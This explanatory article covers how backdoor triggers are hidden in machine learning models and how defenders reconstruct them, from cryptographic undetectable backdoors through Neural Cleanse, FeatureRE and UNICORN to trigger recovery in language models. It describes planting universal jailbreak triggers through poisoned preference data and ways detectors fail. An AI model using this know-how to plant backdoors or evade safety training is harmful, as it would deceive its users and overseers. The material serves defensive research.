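# How backdoor triggers are concealed from detection and search in machine learning models

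## What a backdoor trigger is and what keeps it secret

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on secretly chosen inputs and behave normally on the rest. The trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates the backdoor. It could be a small coloured patch on a photograph, an odd phrase in a sentence, or a few altered digits on a form. Researchers began to study backdoors in neural networks around 2017, at first mostly in image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) and later also in language models.

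Backdoors matter because people often use models that someone else trained. Training needs expensive hardware and uncommon expertise, so organisations outsource it to a cloud service or consultancy, or download a finished model. They receive the model's weights, a file of millions or billions of numbers, and cannot directly read from them what the model will do on an untested input.

A backdoor is of little use to its owner once the defender knows the trigger, because the defender can block that input or retrain the model to ignore it. Some triggers are hidden only by the huge number of possible inputs, and a clever search can find them without trying every input. Finding others would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

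### The loan classifier

The standard illustration comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that decides whether to grant a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had kept back, and the error rate is as low as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. Snoogle can now sell this change to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

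The bank's test fails because it measures behaviour only on the kinds of input in its sample, and triggers almost never appear there. Suppose, for illustration, that the backdoor responds to one particular 64-bit pattern. About one in 2^64 (18 billion billion) ordinary applications would contain that pattern by accident, so a bank that tested a million applications would have roughly a one in 18 trillion chance of hitting it. Snoogle also has reason to want triggers this rare, because frequent ones would reduce the accuracy it promised.

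*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) retells the story with a consultancy that offers "guaranteed approval", and adds a naive backdoor design. The consultancy picks a password to serve as the backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder produce working triggers. The classifier checks whether the least significant digits of an application contain the password. If they do, it returns whatever answer the applicant has encoded next to the password. Otherwise it behaves as trained. Nobody will find the password by chance during testing. But a bank employee who can read the program can see both the check and the password, and anyone who gets hold of one doctored application can copy the password into another. The design therefore lacks two properties that Goldwasser and colleagues had already named, undetectability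 and non-replicability. Undetectability means that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly made one. Non-replicability means that seeing working triggers does not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

Backdoored inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make an honestly trained classifier go wrong. Anyone may find and exploit adversarial examples, whereas a backdoor serves the holder of the key. A trigger can also require a smaller change. For an input of d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed at about √d for a naturally occurring adversarial example and about d^ε for one of their triggers, where ε is a small positive number. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these changes are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

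### What the attacker controls

How well a trigger can be hidden depends on how much control the attacker had over building the model. The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. For example, an outsider may plant pictures on the web that all carry the same small patch and the same false label. If a company collects these pictures and trains a model on them, the model learns to associate the patch with the label. This is called data poisoning, and it has been studied in many experiments. Poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in the trained model, and some defences look for these traces. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore think a backdoor planted through data alone is unlikely to be undetectable to someone who can inspect the whole model.

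Other attackers edit the weights of a finished model. For example, someone might download a popular model, alter it and upload it again. Kalavasis and colleagues mention experimental work on such "handcrafted" backdoors, which relies on rules of thumb. Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction, with a proof, that starts from any finished classifier and needs no training data.

Snoogle is better placed than either, because it controls the whole training process, including the data, the program, the weights and the random numbers from which training starts. In one of the constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, the attacker runs the client's chosen algorithm faithfully on the client's chosen data and tampers only with how the random numbers are drawn. A client who demanded a mathematical proof that the agreed program had run on the agreed data could therefore receive a valid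 proof and still get a backdoored model.

So a defence that works well against poisoned data gives little assurance about a model from a dishonest trainer.

### Four different questions

Claims that a backdoor is undetectable, or that a tool detects backdoors, mean different things depending on which of these questions they address.

- Does this model have a backdoor? The bank would like to know before it accepts delivery.
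- What is the trigger? Trigger reconstruction is the search, usually by optimisation, for an input that activates a suspected backdoor.
- Is this particular input a trigger? Runtime detection deals with one incoming application at a time.
- Can the bank use the model safely anyway? Mitigation means making a model safe to use without first establishing whether it has a backdoor.

Finding a working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, but knowing that a model has a backdoor doesn't necessarily help someone find a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor whose mechanism they make no effort to hide, so someone inspecting the model could be certain it is there. They prove that, without the key, the inspector still cannot efficiently find even one input on which the model behaves differently from the original.

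Runtime detection has an advantage over searching beforehand because the attacker has to submit the trigger to use it. Mitigation can work without finding the trigger at all. If the bank rounded every requested amount to the nearest thousand, it would destroy any trigger in the final digits without needing to know whether one existed, but it would not affect a trigger in the address. Most mitigations similarly depend on a guess about what the trigger looks like.

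Goldwasser and colleagues criticised earlier experimental papers for using "undetectable" colloquially, without defining it. They argued that this invited a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. They also saw their own theorems as a reason to work on neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

### What the defender can see

With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets the defender read the whole model, including its weights. Papers on attacks often use the same two terms for what the attacker can see, but the work on undetectable backdoors always uses them for the defender's access.

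A defender who has the weights can run every black-box test and many others, so a backdoor is harder to hide from white-box inspection. But vendors have legitimate reasons to withhold the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a competitor could use them to work out how the product works, and that they can reveal parts of the training data, perhaps including private records. Honest and dishonest vendors alike could give these reasons for obfuscating a model before delivery, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but is harder to understand.

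### Secrets that survive inspection

Cryptographers have spent decades building mechanisms whose secrets stay hidden even from someone who can inspect every part, so white-box access to a model does not by itself guarantee that a defender will find a backdoor trigger.

Their most basic tool is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. A printed telephone directory is similar, because looking up a number from a name takes seconds, while finding the name for a number means reading through the book. Multiplication of large primes is a candidate one-way function. A computer can quickly multiply two 500-digit primes, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Well-run websites use one-way functions to protect passwords. They store only the function's output for each password and compare outputs at login, so a thief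 who copies the list doesn't get the passwords, even if he can see exactly how the site checks them.

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Some video games similarly build an entire landscape from a short number, so two players who enter the same number get the same hills and rivers. The landscape only has to look natural to players, whereas a cryptographic generator's output has to withstand every efficient test anyone may devise. That output is still far from random. With 128-bit seeds, the generator can produce at most 2^128 different strings, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings if each is a million bits long. Anyone who could try every seed could check whether the generator can produce a given string, but nobody can try 2^128 seeds, and if the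 generator is sound, there is no shortcut.

Efficient indistinguishability carries this idea over to other objects, including models. Picture two packs of cards, one shuffled and the other laid out by a secret rule. The packs differ, and someone who knows the rule sees it immediately, but if every quick inspection without the rule turns up the same things in both, they are indistinguishable for practical purposes. For models the definition takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands the tester either an honestly trained model h or a backdoored model h′. The tester runs some test D, which outputs 0 or 1. The advantage of the test is

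|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|,

the difference in how often it outputs 1 in the two cases. The models are indistinguishable if, for every efficient test, this advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition has no room for a cleverer test that someone may think of next year, because it already covers all efficient ones.

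The last tool, the digital signature, is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. For example, a phone manufacturer signs each software update with its private key, and every phone carries the public key and rejects updates whose signatures fail the check. Someone who takes a phone apart can learn how to recognise a genuine update, but not how to forge one. Old updates don't help either, because by the usual definition of a secure signature, a forger who has seen valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing still cannot sign a new one. A backdoor maker would want triggers with these properties.

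Cryptographers have proved that any one-way function can be used to build both a pseudorandom generator and a signature scheme.

### How firm the assumptions are in late 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem, tested by years of failed attempts to find one. A theorem about hidden backdoors shows that anyone who could efficiently detect the backdoor could use the same method to solve such a problem. In 2026 AI systems joined the attempts to solve these problems, and weakened some of the assumptions.

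An unconditional proof would have to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take an hour but checking a full grid takes seconds. The question was still open in late November 2026. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions, and almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though perhaps not in practice, as the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin. Most computer scientists expect that P differs from NP, and a proof may be near. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the problem. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), theorists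 have regarded this relative as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. But even a proof that P differs from NP would not prove that one-way functions exist. It would show that some instances of some problems are hard, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances.

In October, an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding a faster algorithm. The hypothesis was that solving certain logic puzzles takes time exponential in the number of unknowns. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, stressed that the refutation does not make P equal to NP. It also doesn't give anyone a usable attack. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than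 any computer could store. One-way functions don't depend on the hypothesis, because they only require that inversion take more than polynomial time.

The news about deployed cryptography is harder to interpret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

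Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). RSA is a widely used system for encryption and signatures whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), however, reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and still accept 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken modern encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

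The general theorem about signature-based triggers needs only some one-way function, and many candidates would remain if RSA were broken. But each backdoored model contains a particular signature scheme, and anyone who learned to forge signatures in that scheme could make triggers for that model.

Lattice problems matter more directly because one of the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues depends on them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The hard task is to find a short step, or vector, between grid points when the grid is described only by long, slanting ones. A related problem, learning with errors (LWE), is like working out the price of each item in a shop from many receipts. This is school algebra if the totals are exact, but nobody knows an efficient method if every total is slightly wrong and the shop prints only the last few digits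 of each total. The backdoor relies on a continuous version of LWE, which is as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices.

The assumption behind the backdoor concerns arbitrary lattices, so it is not refuted by the AI-discovered quantum algorithm that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026, which exploits the extra algebraic structure of the lattices behind several post-quantum standards. For the simplest families of these lattices, the algorithm runs in n^O(log n) time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic ones apparently still do. Outside cryptographers who saw the work in advance reached a similar view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found no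 practical danger to the standards, because even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. Anthropic told them it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and they took other results in the same collection as support for the security of those lattices.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) comes closer. This derivation, written by ChatGPT and prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured LWE on ordinary computers, with extensions to general lattice reduction. The attack is conditional and impractical at any realistic size. Its running time is also still well above polynomial, so it is consistent with the belief that no efficient algorithm exists.

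Goldwasser and colleagues base a second white-box construction on sparse PCA, a statistical problem whose presumed hardness rests on that of another problem, planted clique. Planted clique can be pictured as a party where any two guests know each other with probability one half, except that the host has secretly introduced the members of one group to each other. The task is to find the group from the list of who knows whom. In sparse PCA, the data are more like thousands of prices that fluctuate independently, apart from a few that move slightly together, and the task is to find those few. None of the announcements above concerns either problem, but planted clique had a thinner safety margin to begin with. Trying all sets of about 2 log₂ n guests is enough to find the group. For 1,000 guests, that means about 10^41 sets of twenty, which is far too many to try in practice. However, the number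 of sets grows only as n^O(log n), the same rate that led Aaronson to stop counting structured lattices among the quantum-hard problems.

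## Neural Cleanse: finding an image trigger by gradient descent

In experiments on image classifiers, the attacker typically poisons the training data to make a small mark the trigger. Usually only the huge number of possible marks hides this trigger from the defender, with no hard mathematical problem protecting it. Because a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input, a defender with white-box access can use gradient descent to find a working trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that this works against the standard attacks of the time, and most later tools for reconstructing image triggers build on its method.

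### The search

Besides the model, the defender needs some correctly labelled clean pictures and enough computing power to run the model on them many times.

Suppose a backdoor makes a traffic-sign classifier label any picture as a stop sign when a white square is added in the corner. The smallest change that gives every picture the attacker's target label is then no larger than this trigger. Giving every picture some other label, such as "no entry", usually requires changing much more of the image. The defender can measure the size of the smallest change for each class without knowing the trigger.

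Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged, and where the mask is 1, the pattern completely covers the image. The size of the trigger, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque 4-by-4-pixel square has size 16.

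For each class y, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, and the loss ℓ is large when f gives class y a low probability. The first term therefore favours changes that send pictures to class y, and the second favours small changes. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the candidate trigger kept sending more than 99% of the pictures to the class.

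The defender minimises the total by gradient descent. At each step, the defender calculates how a slight change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training a network uses the same procedure, except that here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

### Deciding which size is abnormal

The defender runs one search per class and gets a candidate trigger from each. Even a classifier without a backdoor yields these candidates, because a single change, if large enough, will make it assign every image to any chosen class. The evidence of a backdoor is a candidate much smaller than the rest.

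To measure this, Wang and colleagues take the median of all the sizes and calculate how far each size lies from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The defender flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because one extreme size can shift both considerably.

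The following sizes for a classifier with ten classes are invented.

| Class | Size of smallest change | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 105 | 7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88 | 10 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 110 | 12 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 15 | 83 | 8.61 |
| 6 | 101 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 94 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 120 | 22 | 2.28 |
| 9 | 99 | 1 | 0.10 |

The median size is 98 and the MAD is 6.5, so the denominator is about 9.64. Class 5 has an index of 8.61, and the defender flags it as the target of a backdoor. Class 8's index also exceeds 2, but because reaching that class takes an unusually large change, which is not a sign of a backdoor. If the smallest change for class 5 had size 80, its index would be only 1.87 and the model would pass.

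### What the original tests found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean counterpart of each. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves on poisoned data, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. The trigger in these four was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face classifiers from earlier researchers, whose triggers covered 7% of the picture and were designed to strongly activate particular neurons.

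The most abnormal class had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. Neural Cleanse always flagged the true target class, but in two backdoored models it also flagged classes that were not targets. It wrongly flagged one class in a face classifier with 2,622 classes and 23 in another with 1,283. Wang and colleagues considered these false alarms tolerable because it really was easier to make the models misclassify images as those classes than as the others.

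The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they didn't match the originals exactly. In the digit classifier, the search found a trigger of size 12 in the same corner as the attacker's square, which had size 16. In the two models from earlier researchers, the reconstructed triggers were in the wrong place and about one eleventh and one sixth the size of the originals. A defender can still use an inexact trigger to show that the model has a backdoor, but learns less from it about what the attacker will submit.

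The reconstructed trigger also helps repair a backdoored model. Wang and colleagues added it to a fifth of the pictures in a clean sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the sample once. This reduced the success rate of the attackers' original triggers from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the success rate above 93% in the four models with white-square triggers.

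The main practical drawback of Neural Cleanse is the time it takes to run a separate search for each class. A full scan of the 1,283-class face classifier took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours.

### What the search needs

Gradient descent needs partly correct guesses to raise the probability of the target class a little, so that the defender can improve a poor guess step by step. Networks that learn a trigger from examples tend to respond this way because they don't learn its exact shape. The incomplete square in the digit classifier worked for this reason. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes related evidence from a US government research programme: the output of a backdoored model often changes slowly around inputs that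 contain the trigger. The search therefore only has to reach a broad region, not a single point. A program that checks for an exact password provides no such signal, since it rejects a guess with one wrong digit in the same way as any other wrong guess.

Detection also requires the trigger to be small compared with the changes needed to push images into classes without a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, detection failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit depends on the task. They could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture in the classifier with 1,283 faces, but only up to 18% in the digit classifier, where ordinary changes between classes are smaller.

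Comparing trigger sizes also fails if many classes have small triggers. In the traffic-sign model, the comparison became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small triggers no longer stood out. The searches still found the triggers, and a person looking at the reconstructions could have recognised them.

Neural Cleanse looks for one trigger that works on all inputs, so it may miss a trigger that affects only pictures of one class. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes, and Wang and colleagues found a backdoor of this kind in a digit classifier that way. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, however, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

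### Triggers that spread or vary

By the early 2020s, researchers were studying triggers that don't look like a patch. Some mix a faint pattern into the whole picture, some apply a colour filter, some bend the picture slightly, and some generate a different change for each picture. None of these is well described as a small, fixed mark, though some fit that description better than others.

The mask-and-pattern formula can still describe a faint fixed pattern, because the mask can take a small value everywhere, but such a pattern weakens the assumption about size. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, a mask value of one tenth everywhere adds up to about 102, as much as a solid square of about 10 by 10 pixels, even though a person might hardly notice it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that such triggers are substantially harder to detect than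 patches, partly because they resemble the natural variation among pictures.

When a trigger filters or bends the image, its effect on each pixel depends on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The network may well respond gradually as a filter gets weaker or stronger, but a defender who adjusts the same pattern for every picture cannot use that response to find the trigger. The search then finds a substitute that works on only some pictures.

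In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a ten-class classifier, giving each tool only ten clean pictures per class. The triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed worked on 92% of test pictures when the original trigger was a patch and 91% when it was a blended pattern. The rate fell to between 64% and 74% for three colour filters and to 62% for bending. So the search can still work on a trigger that covers the whole picture if the trigger stays the same from picture to picture.

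### Searching inside the network

A year earlier, much the same team had introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). They argued that the pixel changes a trigger makes may vary from picture to picture, but that the trigger has to produce something constant inside the network, because the network gives the same answer each time. They divided the classifier f into two parts, A and B. A turns a picture into internal features, the numbers its neurons produce, and B turns these features into a class. In backdoored models, they found that triggered pictures gave a certain small group of neurons nearly the same values, whatever else the pictures showed. Geometrically, the features of these pictures lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in feature space.

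FeatureRE searches for this group of neurons and for a way of changing pictures that activates it. The fixed pattern gives way to a small neural network F that can change each picture differently, and the mask m now selects features instead of pixels. The defender minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t)),

where a stands for the features of clean pictures and t for the average features, on the selected neurons, of pictures that F has changed. Three constraints keep the search from finding something trivial. The changed pictures must look like the originals, the selected neurons must take nearly constant values on them, and the mask must select only a small share of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if replacing the selected features in this way sends more than 80% of clean inputs to the target class, so it doesn't need to compare sizes across classes.

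FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly across its main tests. Its advantage over older tools is clearest for colour filters. K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, identified all 20 models with a patch backdoor but none of the 20 with a filter backdoor. FeatureRE identified all 20 patch models and 18 of the filter models. But FeatureRE's central assumption can also fail. When its designers trained models specifically to mix trigger features with ordinary ones, its accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This training also reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94% to 87%, which a customer might notice.

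UNICORN extends the search to the form in which a trigger is simple. A colour filter changes every pixel, but there may be another way of encoding pictures in which the same filter amounts to one small, fixed change. If φ converts a picture into such an encoding and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the triggered picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t).

If φ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN approximates φ and φ⁻¹ with two neural networks, and searches for them together with the mask m and the pattern t.

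A transformation with this much freedom can turn pictures into almost anything, so it can fool even a classifier that has no backdoor. UNICORN therefore also requires the recovered trigger to act on a small group of internal features that determine the classifier's output regardless of the rest of the picture, much as FeatureRE does. Without this requirement, the average success rate of its recovered triggers dropped from 94% to 65%.

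One comparison tested Neural Cleanse and UNICORN on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. Both reached 95% accuracy on fixed pixel patterns. On filters, Neural Cleanse reached 52.5%, hardly better than guessing, and UNICORN reached 97.5%. On triggers that alter more abstract features, such as bending, Neural Cleanse reached 67.5% and UNICORN 92.5%.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

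The most favourable recent assessment of trigger reconstruction comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started to develop backdoor detectors and compare them on hidden test models. Reese and colleagues call the method "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. But on models that locate several objects in a picture, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours per model on average, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a tool designed for the task, needed a few hundred seconds.

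The programme also showed that a small trigger does not always indicate a backdoor. Clean models sometimes have natural triggers, small features that nobody planted but that push images of one class into another. Scanners find these too and raise false alarms. One remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger merely resembles the ordinary differences between two classes, and it improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

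Published success rates probably overstate how well such tools work in practice. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds and found that over 73% tested them on one of two small image datasets, usually with simple visible patches. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, repeating selected tests with harder images and less visible triggers, and the defences performed substantially worse.

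Blended patterns remain difficult even for newer methods. *REFINE* (2025) describes a test of BTI-DBF, a recent reconstruction tool, on a standard set of small images. The tool recovered a patch accurately, but its reconstruction of a blended pattern differed greatly from the original, and removing that reconstruction from incoming images did little to clean them. This test is stricter than the one in the UNICORN paper, which checked only whether a reconstructed trigger worked.

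Comparing trigger sizes can fail on newer kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after adapting CLIP to new tasks by training a short text prompt. The search found triggers with very high success rates for every class in both clean and backdoored models, and could not distinguish the two.

Neural Cleanse (2019) still works against conventional patches if the trigger is reliable. In tests in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), it identified the target class of a backdoor with a high attack success rate, but missed backdoors whose triggers worked less often, because the target class no longer had an unusually small reconstructed trigger. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on backdoors built on sparse PCA, and all three did little better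 than guessing.

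## Recovering triggers from language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A backdoor trigger is usually a short sequence of tokens in the prompt. Neural Cleanse finds triggers for image classifiers by adjusting colours a little at a time, but a defender cannot adjust tokens this way because there are no intermediate tokens to try between, for example, "apple" and "deployment".

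Trying every sequence works only for very short triggers, because each added token multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 triggers of one token, 10 billion of two tokens and 10^15 of three. A defender who could test 1,000 candidates per second would need less than two minutes to test every one-token trigger, about four months for two tokens and more than 30,000 years for three.

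Gradients still give some guidance. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a defender with the weights can calculate which change to an embedding would make a given output more likely. But the changed embedding rarely matches a real token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common search method, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each token in the candidate trigger. The defender runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

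The defender may also not know which output to search for. An image classifier with ten classes requires ten searches, but a language model can produce any text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives this as one reason the older search methods don't carry over directly to language models. It also describes BAIT, a scanner that looks for the target output instead of the trigger. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete the attacker's fixed response once it has the first token, even without the trigger. The defender appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model continues the same way after every prompt, that token may be the start of the attacker's response.

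### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for backdoor) made the task easier by telling participants the target texts. They planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 targets, in each of two language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In an example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a harmless sentence about investing makes the model write a command that tampers with a system file. Participants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers in each model.

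*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones by counting shared word sequences. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output on the submitted triggers matches the target output.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run with GCG had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of only 0.167. Random sentences similar to the known triggers had a recall of about 0.14 because they happened to share some words with the planted triggers. Three older search methods did poorly on both scores, with a REASR of at most 0.056. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the smaller-model track, made the model produce every target, but no team in the competition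 exceeded 17% recall.

They also tested why the searches missed the planted triggers by starting GCG from known triggers. If a planted trigger were the best way to produce its target, the search should stay there. In the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third of the planted triggers and moved from the rest to strings that made the target even more likely. A search that only maximises the target's probability can therefore move past the planted trigger. The organisers had also trained the models specifically to resist GCG and similar methods, which may have made the planted triggers harder to find.

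A search for trigger strings can also find strings that force unwanted outputs from a model without a backdoor, so finding a string that works is weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding a small patch that fools an image classifier. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore added a verification stage to their search. They reword the prompts and perturb the candidate string to distinguish real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

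### The 2024 competition on jailbreak triggers

Entrants in a 2024 competition had to find triggers that work on any prompt. The organisers prepared five copies of LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). They trained each copy to refuse harmful requests, using human judgements about which of two answers is better, but poisoned a quarter of the judgements by adding a secret string after the request and marking the harmful answer as better. This made the string a universal jailbreak, text that bypasses the model's safety training whatever the request.

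Participants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. The organisers appended it to 2,300 questions and used another model to rate how safe the answers were. A lower total rating across the five models meant a better submission. The total was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the twelve submissions reached −33.4, the next two reached −29.7 and −20.4, and the weakest did no better than using no trigger.

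The two leading entries made use of all five models coming from the same original. Training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often, so the embeddings of each planted trigger's tokens should differ most from those of the same tokens in the other four models. The winning team used this comparison to reduce 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 tokens, there are about 300 million five-token sequences, compared with about 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

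Krystof Mitka, who came second in the competition, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. In another model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English without spaces, so Mitka guessed "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which was correct except for a missing exclamation mark at the end. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced even more harmful answers than the trigger did.

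These results are better than those of 2023, but the method is hard to use elsewhere. As Rando and colleagues point out, a defender is unlikely to have several models that differ only in their triggers. The backdoors were also deliberately strong, because a high share of the data was poisoned.

### Signals in *The Trigger in the Haystack*

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, designed by a team at Microsoft, that needs only the suspect model. The scanner exploits the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. Chat models receive each message between special markers. If a defender enters only the markers that come before a user's message, the model writes a message itself, and backdoored models often write a poisoned example, including the trigger, request and response. For a backdoor with a fixed response, 54% to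 95% of these leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 51% for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

The other signals show which part of a leaked text is the trigger. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The backdoored models draw on earlier trigger tokens when processing later ones, but draw very little on the trigger when processing the request that follows. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the attention weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the trigger largely independently of the request.

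A trigger also makes the output more predictable. Normally many different continuations are plausible after a request for a poem, but a trigger with a fixed response leaves only one. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p · log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. It is zero if one token is certain. Finally, the output after a trigger differs greatly from what the model would otherwise have written.

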